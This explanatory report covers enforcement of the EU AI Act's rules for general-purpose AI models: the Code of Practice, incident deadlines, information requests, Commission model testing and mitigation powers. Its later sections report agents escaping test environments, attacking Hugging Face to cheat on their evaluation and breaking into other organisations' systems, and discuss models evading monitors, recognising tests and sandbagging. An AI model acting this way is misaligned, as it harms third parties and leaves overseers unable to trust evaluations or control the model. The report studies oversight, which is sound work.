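Signing the Code is voluntary, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Both have confirmed that this one is adequate, so providers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. The Commission can also give a code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, but the Act does not specify how that would affect a company that had refused to sign.

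The Code's opening objectives state that adherence to it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The Commission could accept that a signatory had completed every step and still find that it had failed to mitigate a systemic risk, although the Commission would then need a good explanation of what the company should have done differently.

A company that breaks a commitment under the Code does not automatically breach the Act. It could try to show that it met Article 55 in some other way, though it would be doing so after departing from a method it had publicly chosen. The Commission promised that, for the first year, it would treat new signatories as acting in good faith and not hold gaps in implementation against them. This leniency ended in August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect.

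A company that does not sign the Code must show its compliance by other means. The European Commission's FAQ on signing suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's own measures with those in the Code, so the Code is likely to be the standard of comparison even for companies that do not sign. These companies may also get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work. With signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they are following the Code.

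### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission announced 26 signatories to the Code on 1 August 2025 (Kroet 2025, Euronews). In September 2026, its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety and security chapter. The page gives no reason for the difference, but includes a note that some signatories may not appear immediately.

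| Position in September 2026 | Companies | How they show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 14 others | By following the Code |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI | By following that chapter, and by other means for transparency and copyright |
| Not on the list | Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others | By other adequate means throughout |

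According to the technology news site TechInformed, Meta refused to sign the Code in the summer of 2025, saying that it set Europe "down the wrong path", xAI called the rest of the Code "overreach", and no Chinese company had signed.

The length of the list is a poor guide to how many companies are assessing systemic risk under the Code, because the safety and security chapter matters only for providers of the most advanced models. Many of the 21 companies are small or build models for narrower purposes. Among the companies with the largest models, xAI's signature was useful to the Commission because the company accepted the safety and security chapter, whatever it thought of the rest of the Code. For Meta, the Commission has to judge a system that the company designed itself.

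### The objection that companies set their own limits

Signatories set the risk limits by which they judge their own models, so a company under commercial pressure has a reason to choose limits that its next product will meet. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), defining an unacceptable level of risk "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept". Under the Code, the company's own staff make this decision, although any harm would fall mostly on people outside the company.

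The Code also gives companies some discretion over how much they write down. A framework need contain only a "high-level description" of the processes for assessing and reducing risk. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, drew up a template framework from the Code, a Californian law on frontier AI and best practice. METR interprets this description as covering how the company will comply with Commitments 2 to 6. A company that read the requirement more narrowly could write much less about how it will test its models. Carey (2025) finds a similar openness in the Act itself, arguing in *Regulating Uncertainty* that it builds the uncertainty about systemic risk into a flexible legal category instead of resolving it.

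Defenders answer by comparing the Code with what companies did before. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue that the chapter sets a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices". The AI Frontiers guest commentary *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) likewise credits the Code with turning the Act's broad requirements into concrete standards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares the rule on criteria with companies' own policies as of November 2025, gives the defenders some support. It names a published framework for only five of the eight developers it covers, and none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

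The Code's text also supports the defenders, because a signatory must justify why its limit ensures acceptable risk. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The AI Office can compare several companies' justifications and ask the one with the loosest limit to explain it. A fixed legal number would have been easier to enforce, but nobody had a well-founded one in 2025, and any test score written into the Code would soon have gone out of date.

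This answers the charge that the Code lets companies do as they like, but it does much less to show that their limits will be low enough. Two signatories can set different limits for the same risk, each with a plausible justification, and the Code does not require them to converge. A company also knows its model far better than the regulator reading the report. Outside evaluators therefore matter more than their place in an appendix suggests, because they are the only people besides the company who must get a chance to test the model before its release.

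CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, told Agence Europe that the Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". But Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, argued in a statement included in the IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* that providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the Code. He wanted robust oversight and real consequences for companies that fell short. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, also think the Code's success will depend on political will and the capacity to enforce it. To enforce it, the AI Office will need staff who can read a safety case of several hundred pages and notice errors such as an allowance of 2 points that should have been 6.

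## Information requests, incident reports and expert alerts

A Model Report describes a model as its provider saw it around the time of release. To learn what happens afterwards, or what the provider missed, the AI Office relies on incident reports from providers, complaints from firms that build on their models, tips from employees and warnings from the scientific panel. If these leave gaps, the Commission can demand information under Article 91, a power it first used in August 2026.

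### What providers must report

Providers send documents to the AI Office through EU SEND, a secure exchange platform. According to the European Commission, these include notifications of systemic-risk models, Safety and Security Frameworks, Model Reports and serious incident reports.

Article 55 requires a provider to report a serious incident "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. The Code of Practice does, in Commitment 9. The time runs from the day the company learns that its model played a part:

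| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. For example, if a company discovers on 1 March that one of its agents has broken into another firm's servers, its first report to the AI Office is due by 6 March. If it files on that day, an update is due by 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 15 April, the final report is due by 14 June.

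The Code's deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches goes further than the Act, whose definition of a serious incident has no category for cyber-attacks. An agent could copy a company's files without hurting anyone, damaging anything or affecting critical infrastructure. A provider that has not signed the Code could then argue that it has nothing to report, at least if the files contained no personal data, though a signatory would find that much harder to argue.

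All these deadlines start only when the company notices the incident. Signatories to the Code are therefore expected to look for incidents in sources such as media reports, research papers and social media, and to give users and downstream firms a way to contact them. If a company still never finds out what its agent did on someone else's network, the deadline never starts.

### Complaints and tips

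A downstream provider, such as a firm selling a legal research tool built on another company's model, can complain under Article 89 that the model's maker has broken Articles 53 to 55. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the firm must show that it qualifies as a downstream provider, give reasons for its complaint and supply enough information for the Commission to assess it. The firm can write in any official EU language. It must identify itself, but the Commission handles complaints confidentially.

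The firm might complain, for example, that the maker refuses to explain the model's limits, so the firm cannot make its own product comply. The firm will know much less about how the maker trained the model or protects the weights. It may also hesitate to accuse a supplier its whole product depends on, since it cannot complain anonymously.

A complaint does not establish a breach, but a well-supported one can give the AI Office the facts it needs to open an inquiry, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. If the Commission opens formal proceedings that could lead to a fine, it must let the complainant comment before closing them without one, under the implementing regulation reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

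Article 89 gives only downstream providers the right to lodge a complaint. If an escaped agent attacks a company's servers, the company can write to the AI Office like anyone else, but it cannot lodge a complaint under this article unless it also builds on the model.

Employees and others with a professional connection to a provider or deployer can use a separate AI Act Whistleblower Tool, which does accept anonymous reports, to report violations that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. For example, an engineer could tell the AI Office that managers had left a failed test out of a Model Report, an omission that customers and outside experts would be unlikely to discover. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower directive, which prohibits retaliation, to breaches of the AI Act. However, many of the engineers who build the largest models work in the United States, where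 their protection would depend mainly on American law.

### Qualified alerts from the scientific panel

The scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert under Article 90. It needs reason to suspect one of two things:

- that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level;
- that a model meets the conditions in Article 51 and so belongs in the systemic-risk class.

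"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, but under the first ground the panel must be able to identify a specific danger. If members found that a new model gave working instructions for shutting down a common type of hospital network, they could describe the risk and the evidence. A general worry that models are improving too quickly would not be enough. The panel could use the second ground for a model whose maker never notified the Commission, or for a distilled model below the compute threshold.

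The alert must identify a contact at the provider, describe the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons. The AI Office informs the AI Board, and the Commission may then use its powers to look into the matter, though the Act does not oblige it to.

The panel's experts work outside the companies, so they may suspect a problem without having the documents to confirm it. Under Article 91(3), the panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The panel must substantiate its request and show that access to the information is necessary and proportionate for its tasks. According to Springlex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance*, the AI Office assesses whether to issue the request.

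The panel has 60 members. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in October 2026 that the Commission draws on the panel's recommendations, according to the Arabic news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (Arab48, 2026).

### What the Commission can ask under Article 91

The Commission can request information from a provider without first receiving an alert or a complaint. Under *Article 91*, as published by the European Commission, it can ask for the documentation that the provider had to draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and for any additional information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The provider should already have the documentation, but it may have to produce the additional information, such as a list of every outside evaluator who tested a model and the access each one had.

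A company could use the necessity test to object to some requests. It could refuse to answer a question about an unreleased research model, for example, although the Commission could reply that the answer is relevant to the models the company sells.

Every request must contain:

- its legal basis and purpose;
- the information that the Commission wants;
- a deadline for the answer;
- the fines under Article 101 for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

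Article 91 sets no minimum or maximum deadline for answering an information request. The provider or its representative must supply the information. Lawyers can answer for the provider, but the provider remains fully responsible for what its lawyers send.

Before sending a request, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider. This can save both sides time, because the provider can explain which test records it keeps and the AI Office can then ask for those instead of all documents on safety testing. The dialogue is optional, so a provider cannot block a request on the grounds that the AI Office never offered one.

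A company that cooperates well can also avoid a formal request. In an interview on 26 August 2026, Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some for months, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

A false answer can lead to a fine even if the model is safe. If a company writes that outside evaluators spent 20 days on the version without filters when they spent five, it has supplied incorrect information, whatever the evaluators found. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that giving misleading answers is "finable on its own". The Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, so a careless mistake can lead to a fine, but one the company took care to avoid should not.

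In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can demand facts and documents but cannot force a company to give answers that amount to admitting an infringement. Article 91 contains no such rule, but the courts would probably apply the same principle to it. The Commission could then ask how many agents left a test environment in July, but it could not insist on an answer to "Did you fail to ensure adequate cybersecurity?"

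### Whether a "simple" request is binding

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office titled its first letters "Simple request for information". In other areas of EU law, companies do not have to answer a simple request. In competition investigations, for example, a company may ignore a simple request from the Commission, but if it replies, its answers must not be incorrect or misleading. It must reply if the Commission demands the information by formal decision.

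The amended AI Act has the same two forms of request, but only for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises under Article 75. According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request about such a system. Article 91, which covers models, has only one form of request, under which the provider "shall supply the information requested".

| Request | Must the company answer? | Fine for a misleading answer? |
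|---|---|---|
| To a model provider, under Article 91 | Yes | Yes |
| About an AI system under Article 75, as a simple request | No | Yes |
| About an AI system under Article 75, by decision | Yes | Yes |

A model provider must therefore answer an Article 91 request even if the request's title contains the word "simple". Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen likewise said that requests for information "will become mandatory" from August 2026, as reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The duty to reply depends on the legal basis, which the letter must state. If a letter cites only Article 75 and asks about a chatbot rather than the model behind it, the company does not have to reply unless the letter takes the form of a decision.

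Euractiv reports that if a company ignores the Commission's first request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine if it fails to answer that one. Article 101 does not require a second request, but sending one would help the Commission. A company that ignored a letter called "simple" could say that it had misunderstood the title and had not been negligent, but it could not say so after a reminder that it had to answer.

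### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. This date comes from Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed on 26 August that the requests had already gone out. Virkkunen also told Euractiv that day that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Mondaq's date may come from her LinkedIn post about the requests, published on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

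The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, including Chinese firms. The Commission has not named the companies. When Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received one, none replied immediately.

Reports differ on how many companies had to answer questions about safety. Mondaq links the figure of more than 30 to questions about copyright and training data, whereas the AFP report in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* uses it for all the requests. Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Most likely, more than 30 companies received a request, and a smaller group with the most capable models also had to answer the safety questions. The copyright questions went to companies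 that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal enquiries.

Virkkunen described the safety questions in her interview with Euractiv. They covered three subjects:

- **Security:** how companies protect their models and the physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model.
- **Outside evaluation:** how much access companies give to external evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside.
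- **Monitoring:** how companies keep track of the use of a model after its release.

The question about theft by an AI is consistent with the Code, which treats AI models as possible insiders.

The Act accepts internal as well as external testing, and the Code's rule on outside evaluators has two exceptions. A company could therefore answer that nobody outside had tested its new model and still be within the rules, if it could show that one of the exceptions applied. Virkkunen later made the law sound stricter than it is when she told Portuguese journalists in November that companies with a very capable model must use external experts to test it.

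A request does not mean the Commission suspects the company of a breach. The implementing regulation allows the Commission to use its investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings. By early November, all the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

### The summer incidents

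In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models left a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. A Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public (Foo 2026, Reuters). The official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally".

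Euronews later reported that the information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned these two incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Euronews also reported that the AI Office sent the requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The August questions, as Virkkunen described them, were more general. The answers would have shown the Commission how a company protects and monitors its models, but not necessarily what had happened in July.

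The specific questions came on Friday 6 November, when the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic again. Virkkunen revealed this a few days later in Lisbon, where she spoke to four Portuguese news outlets. According to DN, the Commission wanted to know:

- how many incidents there had been;
- what kinds of incident had occurred in Europe;
- which models had caused them;
- how the companies had changed their practices afterwards.

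A Commission spokesperson said the questions also covered reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarising an article in the news outlet Rapporteur).

One way to monitor an agent is to have people or another program read the reasoning it writes before it acts, looking for signs that it plans to do something forbidden. This works only if the reasoning is readable and reflects what the model then does. Suppose a company justified a release in its Model Report partly on the ground that a monitor catches 95 out of 100 attempts to leave the test environment. If the next version's reasoning is harder to follow and the monitor catches only 60, it misses eight times as many attempts. The company can no longer rely on the old justification and, under the Code, would have to update the report.

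### What the Commission did not know

Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had received reports from the companies but did not have a complete picture of the incidents. It did not know how many there had been or which had occurred in Europe, and it had learned of some from the press. She said that other companies had had incidents too, and she thought that companies themselves were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing.

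This does not prove that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the reporting rules. Virkkunen said that providers must always report incidents, but Article 55 requires this only for serious ones, and lawyers dispute whether the duty extends to models still in testing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that she said yes when asked whether the two companies had reported their incidents. Some of the cases she had read about in the press may also have involved other companies.

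Her remark about companies not knowing what their agents do is more worrying for the regulator. A fine can punish a provider that conceals an incident, and a whistleblower can expose it, but neither helps if nobody at the company has noticed the incident. Another information request would not help much either, because a company can only report what it knows. In November, The Future Society and other groups wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties in the Act depend on providers' own declarations. As Uuk reports, they want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example on computing power and test results.

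Virkkunen told the journalists that enforcement always begins with requests for information, but that the Commission could also open investigations.

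## How the Commission can test a model itself

Under Article 92, the Commission can get access to a model and test it, or appoint outside experts to do so. This means it doesn't have to rely only on what the company knows and chooses to write down in answer to an information request. The Commission set out the practical arrangements in an implementing regulation, a more detailed law made under the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute, the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's powers began.

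### When the Commission may test

*Article 92* of the AI Act (European Commission text, current to 27 July 2026) lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at Union level, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

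The AI Office can run a compliance evaluation on any general-purpose model, but only after the information it has gathered proves insufficient to assess compliance. For example, if a provider claims that its filters block 99% of requests for help with pathogens but cannot produce the test records, the AI Office can test the filters. If the records are complete and show that the filters block only 60%, the AI Office has little reason to test them because it already has its evidence.

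The AI Office can carry out a risk evaluation only on a model with systemic risk, but it does not have to send an information request first, wait for an alert or suspect a breach. The lobby group CCIA Europe (2026) argued in its comments on the draft regulation that access to a model should be a last resort. Article 92 supports that position for compliance evaluations, but for risk evaluations the group has to rely on the more general rule in Article 78 that authorities may request only data they strictly need.

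For both kinds, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board of member-state representatives, but it could go ahead against the Board's advice. Article 92 has no exception for emergencies and sets no deadline for the Board to respond. If a model were helping someone shut down hospital networks, the AI Office would still have to consult the Board at very short notice.

The AI Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards before requesting access. BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wanted to make this dialogue compulsory because it could make more intrusive access unnecessary. The Commission kept it optional. A compulsory dialogue would have given every provider advance notice of a test and time to prepare the model.

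### The access decision

To get access, the Commission adopts a decision addressed to the provider. Under Article 2 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, the decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, and the time limit for providing it. The AI Act also requires the Commission to state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for the request, and the fines for refusing.

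The decision can set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before an answer) and throughput (how many requests the connection can handle in a given time). These settings can determine whether a test is feasible. Suppose evaluators want to run an AI agent 2,000 times and each run takes 500 calls to the model, for a total of one million calls. If the provider allows 10 calls a minute, the test takes 69 days. At 1,000 calls a minute, it takes less than 17 hours.

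The provider must also ensure that access is "not subject to technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A low limit on calls would be a technical constraint. Terms of use could be one of the other constraints, since companies often ban requests that evaluators need to make, such as asking for help with a weapon. A provider that suspended the evaluators' account for such requests would probably break this rule.

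A provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. The Commission then considers whether an extension would harm its investigation. According to PPC Land (2026), AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, complained that the draft gave companies no way to contest the terms of access before they had to comply. The final text contains no such procedure, so a company that finds the terms excessive would have to go to court.

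### From a customer's view to an employee's

Article 2 lists several kinds of access without defining them. In ordinary technical terms, they would let evaluators do the following:

| Kind of access | What evaluators could do |
|---|---|
| Application programming interface (API) | Send requests and read the answers, as a customer would |
| Internal access | Use the model inside the company, possibly with tools or settings that customers never get |
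| Source code | Read the programs that train, run or filter the model |
| Model weights | Run the model separately, examine its internal calculations and retrain it |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check which version is running and with which safeguards |
| System state | See and change what the model is working with during a session, such as its memory |

The Commission's access can include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and the list of access types is open-ended. If a company's engineers can switch off the model's filters or read its unedited reasoning, the Commission can ask to do the same.

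However, the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. The Commission would struggle to justify requesting a model's weights to check a summary of its training data. It would have a much better case for requesting them to test whether a well-funded group could retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

BSA wanted the Commission to drop source code, weights and employee-level access from the list. Its objection to source code is weak, because Article 92 names source code. Its argument on weights is stronger, because the Act does not mention them, providers have a legal duty to protect them, and each additional copy could be stolen. BSA proposed that evaluators use a controlled interface or a secure environment in which the developer keeps custody. The regulation also allows the Commission to ask to work with the weights on the company's own machines, which would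 remove most of the risk.

BSA also feared that the power to "modify" the system state would let officials change how a live model behaves. The Commission kept the word, but the final text refers to the state "during interaction with the model", which suggests that evaluators could modify the state in their own session, not in the service customers use. They could, for example, insert a false memory that a test had ended and see whether the model then behaved differently.

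BSA pointed out that the provider of an open-weight model may not control the machines on which the model runs. The regulation does not specify whose infrastructure it covers. The Commission can download such a model and test its own copy, but that would not show how another company had configured the copy it offers to customers.

### Switching off the provider's logs

Providers normally log who uses a model and what they ask it. The Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

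Without this power, a company could read the Commission's test questions during the test. Suppose evaluators find 50 phrasings in the first week that get past the model's filters. The company sees them in its logs and blocks all 50. In the second week the model refuses everything, and the evaluators conclude that it is much safer, although a new phrasing could still get past the filters.

The industry's main objection concerns security. BSA argued that a provider needs logs to verify that evaluators use their access only for the stated purpose, and CCIA Europe argued that disabling logs could conflict with the provider's cybersecurity duty under Article 55. The objection is serious when evaluators can access the model's weights, because if someone stole their login details and copied the model, logs might be the only evidence. Much less could be stolen through an ordinary interface.

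The Commission can use this power only as far as necessary, so it could have a provider stop recording questions and answers but keep recording who connected, when, and how much data left its servers. This would be close to the jointly agreed logging protocol that BSA proposed.

### Choosing independent experts

The Commission can have outside experts evaluate a model on its behalf. They must meet the same criteria as members of the scientific panel, which cover expertise in AI, independence from providers and the ability to work objectively. The Commission normally invites applications, and it can keep a standing list of experts it can appoint without a further selection procedure. It can also appoint panel members directly or hire experts under the EU's procurement rules.

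To judge independence, the Commission must consider:

- whether the expert shares owners, governance, management, staff or resources with a provider;
- whether the expert has already carried out evaluations for the Commission;
- whether the expert has had a contract with the provider concerned, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months.

A link to a provider does not automatically exclude an expert. The Commission could appoint a researcher who left an AI company five months ago, although it would have to take the recent contract into account. Each expert must also file a declaration of interest and remain independent throughout the appointment.

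The Future of Life Institute's submission, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), compared the draft with practice at other EU bodies. The European Medicines Agency, for example, restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. Uuk accepted that equally strict rules would be impractical at first because so few people can evaluate advanced models. He proposed letting industry staff move into evaluation freely until 2 August 2028, with stricter limits on past ties after that. He also proposed barring experts from joining a provider for 12 months after an appointment, so that nobody could write a favourable assessment in the hope of a job. The Commission did not adopt that bar, so an expert could start working for a company soon after testing its model.

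A provider can submit reasoned observations about an expert's suitability. The Commission may dismiss the expert on the basis of these observations only if they "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the criteria. The provision mistakenly refers to observations under paragraph 4, but the right to make them is in paragraph 5.

CCIA Europe objected to appointing members of the scientific panel to evaluate models, because the panel's job is to warn the AI Office about risks. An expert who had signed an alert about a model would have a reason to find the danger it described. The independence rules that the European Commission (2025) adopted for the panel deal with ties to providers, not this conflict. But Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to appoint panel members, and it should usually be able to choose one of the 60 who had no part in the alert.

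The AI Office is also developing a way to score the outside evaluators that providers hire under the Code. It discussed the proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission has separate criteria for its own experts, but the same few organisations are likely to be interested in both kinds of work. An evaluator that a provider had recently paid would have to explain that contract if the Commission wanted to appoint it.

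### What changed between the draft and the final text

The Commission published its draft on 12 March 2026, took comments until 9 April and adopted the regulation on 20 July. Several changes match requests in the comments, although the Commission does not explain in the recitals why it made them.

| Subject | Draft of March 2026 | Final text of July 2026 | Related request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extent of access | A list of possible kinds, not tied to the purpose of the test | The same kinds, but appropriate to the evaluation's objectives | BSA wanted a test of necessity and proportionality |
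| Logging | Provider may have to "disable and remove" it | Provider may have to disable it | BSA and CCIA Europe wanted the power removed |
| Experts' past contracts | The previous 12 months | At least the previous 12 months | Uuk wanted the Commission to look back further in time |
| Declaration of interest | Not required | Required | Uuk |
| Objections to an expert | No formal right | Reasoned observations | CCIA Europe |
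| Removing an expert | No specific rule | The Commission may end the appointment | Uuk |

The industry groups gained some procedural protection but did not get the Commission to narrow the list. CCIA Europe wanted to remove the power to impose interim measures, which are urgent orders that can keep a model off the market, while the Future of Life Institute wanted to extend it.

The institute also failed to get several changes it thought important. Uuk had asked the Commission to publish summaries of its findings, to set evaluation periods that reflect a model's complexity and risk, and to state explicitly that evaluators could test versions with and without safeguards. The Commission can still request the version without safeguards in an individual access decision. But because it has no duty to publish, outsiders may never learn that it tested a model or what it found.

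### Staff, contractors and computing power

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). The whole AI Office had around 125 in October, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

By a rough calculation, if the AI Office assigned four people to each of the Code's four specified risks for the suggested minimum of 20 business days, testing one model would occupy 16 people for about a month. Testing two models at once would occupy 32 of the 36 people, leaving four to read Model Reports, follow up incidents and prepare the next tests.

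Five members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission in May 2026 that the AI Office's resources did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks". The July amendments did not set a budget for the office. The Commission's plan for the office includes a lead scientific adviser to ensure the quality of its evaluations, but the adviser would still need staff to run the tests.

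Contractors can do some of the testing. The AI Office has set up a consortium of the consultancies Capgemini and Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory, LNE, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. Capgemini will model the risks of AI-enabled cyber-attacks, build evaluation tools and carry out technical assessments on demand. Article 92 does not require an audit before release, and the Commission can choose never to test a particular model, though ITPro suggests that the programme could lead to mandatory pre-release audits. Large consultancies may help their clients install AI models, so the Commission would need to check a consultancy for contracts with providers before appointing it to carry out an evaluation.

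On 1 December 2026, Greece's minister for digital governance and AI, Dimitris Papastergiou, proposed using the computing power of Europe's AI Factories, centres built around public supercomputers, to help the AI Office check companies' safeguards independently. The Greek news site Newsit reported that he presented the idea to EU telecommunications ministers in Brussels and argued that governments could not let technology companies decide how much risk society should bear.

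The proposal would help most with open-weight models. The Next Web reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, running it takes 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than any one chip holds. A closed model normally runs on machines that its provider controls, so extra public computing power would help little unless the provider handed over the weights or the AI Office needed the computing power to run the test environment.

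Access can also depend on a foreign government. The Next Web reported that before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to access some leading models, including Anthropic's Mythos. According to The New Indian Express, the EU took months to test Mythos following US export control orders, and an unnamed EU official admitted that this could happen again. The Commission can now fine a company for refusing access, but the company could face an American penalty for granting it. The Commission has promised a plan for structured access to such models.

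### What a test can show about misalignment

A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving its users or evading controls. Tests are much better at finding such behaviour than at ruling it out. A model that lies to its evaluators once has shown that it can lie under those conditions, but one that tells the truth might still lie under others.

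If evaluators give an agent 1,000 opportunities to leave its test environment and it never tries, they can be 95% confident that it would try in fewer than 0.3% of such cases. This follows from a common statistical rule that divides three by the number of trials. If customers ran the agent 100,000 times a day in similar conditions, it could still try up to 300 times a day.

The calculation assumes that the agent treats a test like real work. If it recognised nine out of ten tests and behaved well for that reason alone, only 100 of the runs would provide useful evidence, and the upper limit would rise to 3%. The evaluators might not know this had happened.

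METR ran into a version of this problem in its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. Uuk quotes METR as saying that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. METR's tests could not have reliably detected deliberate underperformance, though this does not mean that o3 underperformed deliberately. Uuk concludes that evaluators could not have detected it without access to the model's internal reasoning. That is a little too strong, since evaluators might notice a model failing easy tasks after solving harder ones, but access to its reasoning would give them a much better chance.

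Evaluators could also use the weights to retrain the model on a task it appears to be bad at. If its score jumped after very little training, it might have had the ability all along. They could also change the system state to remove any signs that the model is being tested. These methods would make concealment harder but would not prove that a model was aligned.

According to The Next Web, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July to cheat on their own evaluation. A high score obtained that way would be weak evidence of the skill the test was supposed to measure. Records of what the agents did would be far more informative, so the Commission has good reason to ask for system access and incident logs as well as test results. It would also need an environment secure enough to contain the agents it tested.

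The AI Office is considering longer and closer access. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invited proposals for an online workshop in January on "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators work with a company's models, staff and documents over an extended period. Suggested topics include access to internal-only models and incident records, and the evaluators' right to publish their findings. Evaluators who stayed for months could look for misalignment in a model's everyday work, where there are fewer signs of a test.

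According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies. She considers this access necessary but insufficient, because companies still decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. For instance, two companies might both report finding no sign of sandbagging when one had looked for three days and the other for thirty.

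## Requests to mitigate risk, restrict a model or recall it

When a provider's answers or an evaluation reveal a problem, the Commission can ask the provider to fix it under Article 93. In the text that the European Commission publishes, the Commission may request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- **Point (a):** measures to comply with the duties in Articles 53 and 54;
- **Point (b):** measures to mitigate risk, where an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
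- **Point (c):** restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Point (c) contains the harshest measures, yet it is point (b) that has the strictest condition.

### Point (a) and the missing Article 55

Under point (a), the Commission can ask a provider to write a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data or appoint a representative in the EU. But point (a) does not cover Article 55, which contains the four extra duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission therefore cannot use it to make a provider carry out adversarial testing, report a serious incident or protect its model's weights adequately.

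The Commission has some ways around this. Article 53 requires providers to document how they tested the model, so the Commission can request missing records under point (a), but not missing tests. It can also fine a provider for breaching Article 55 without requesting a measure first.

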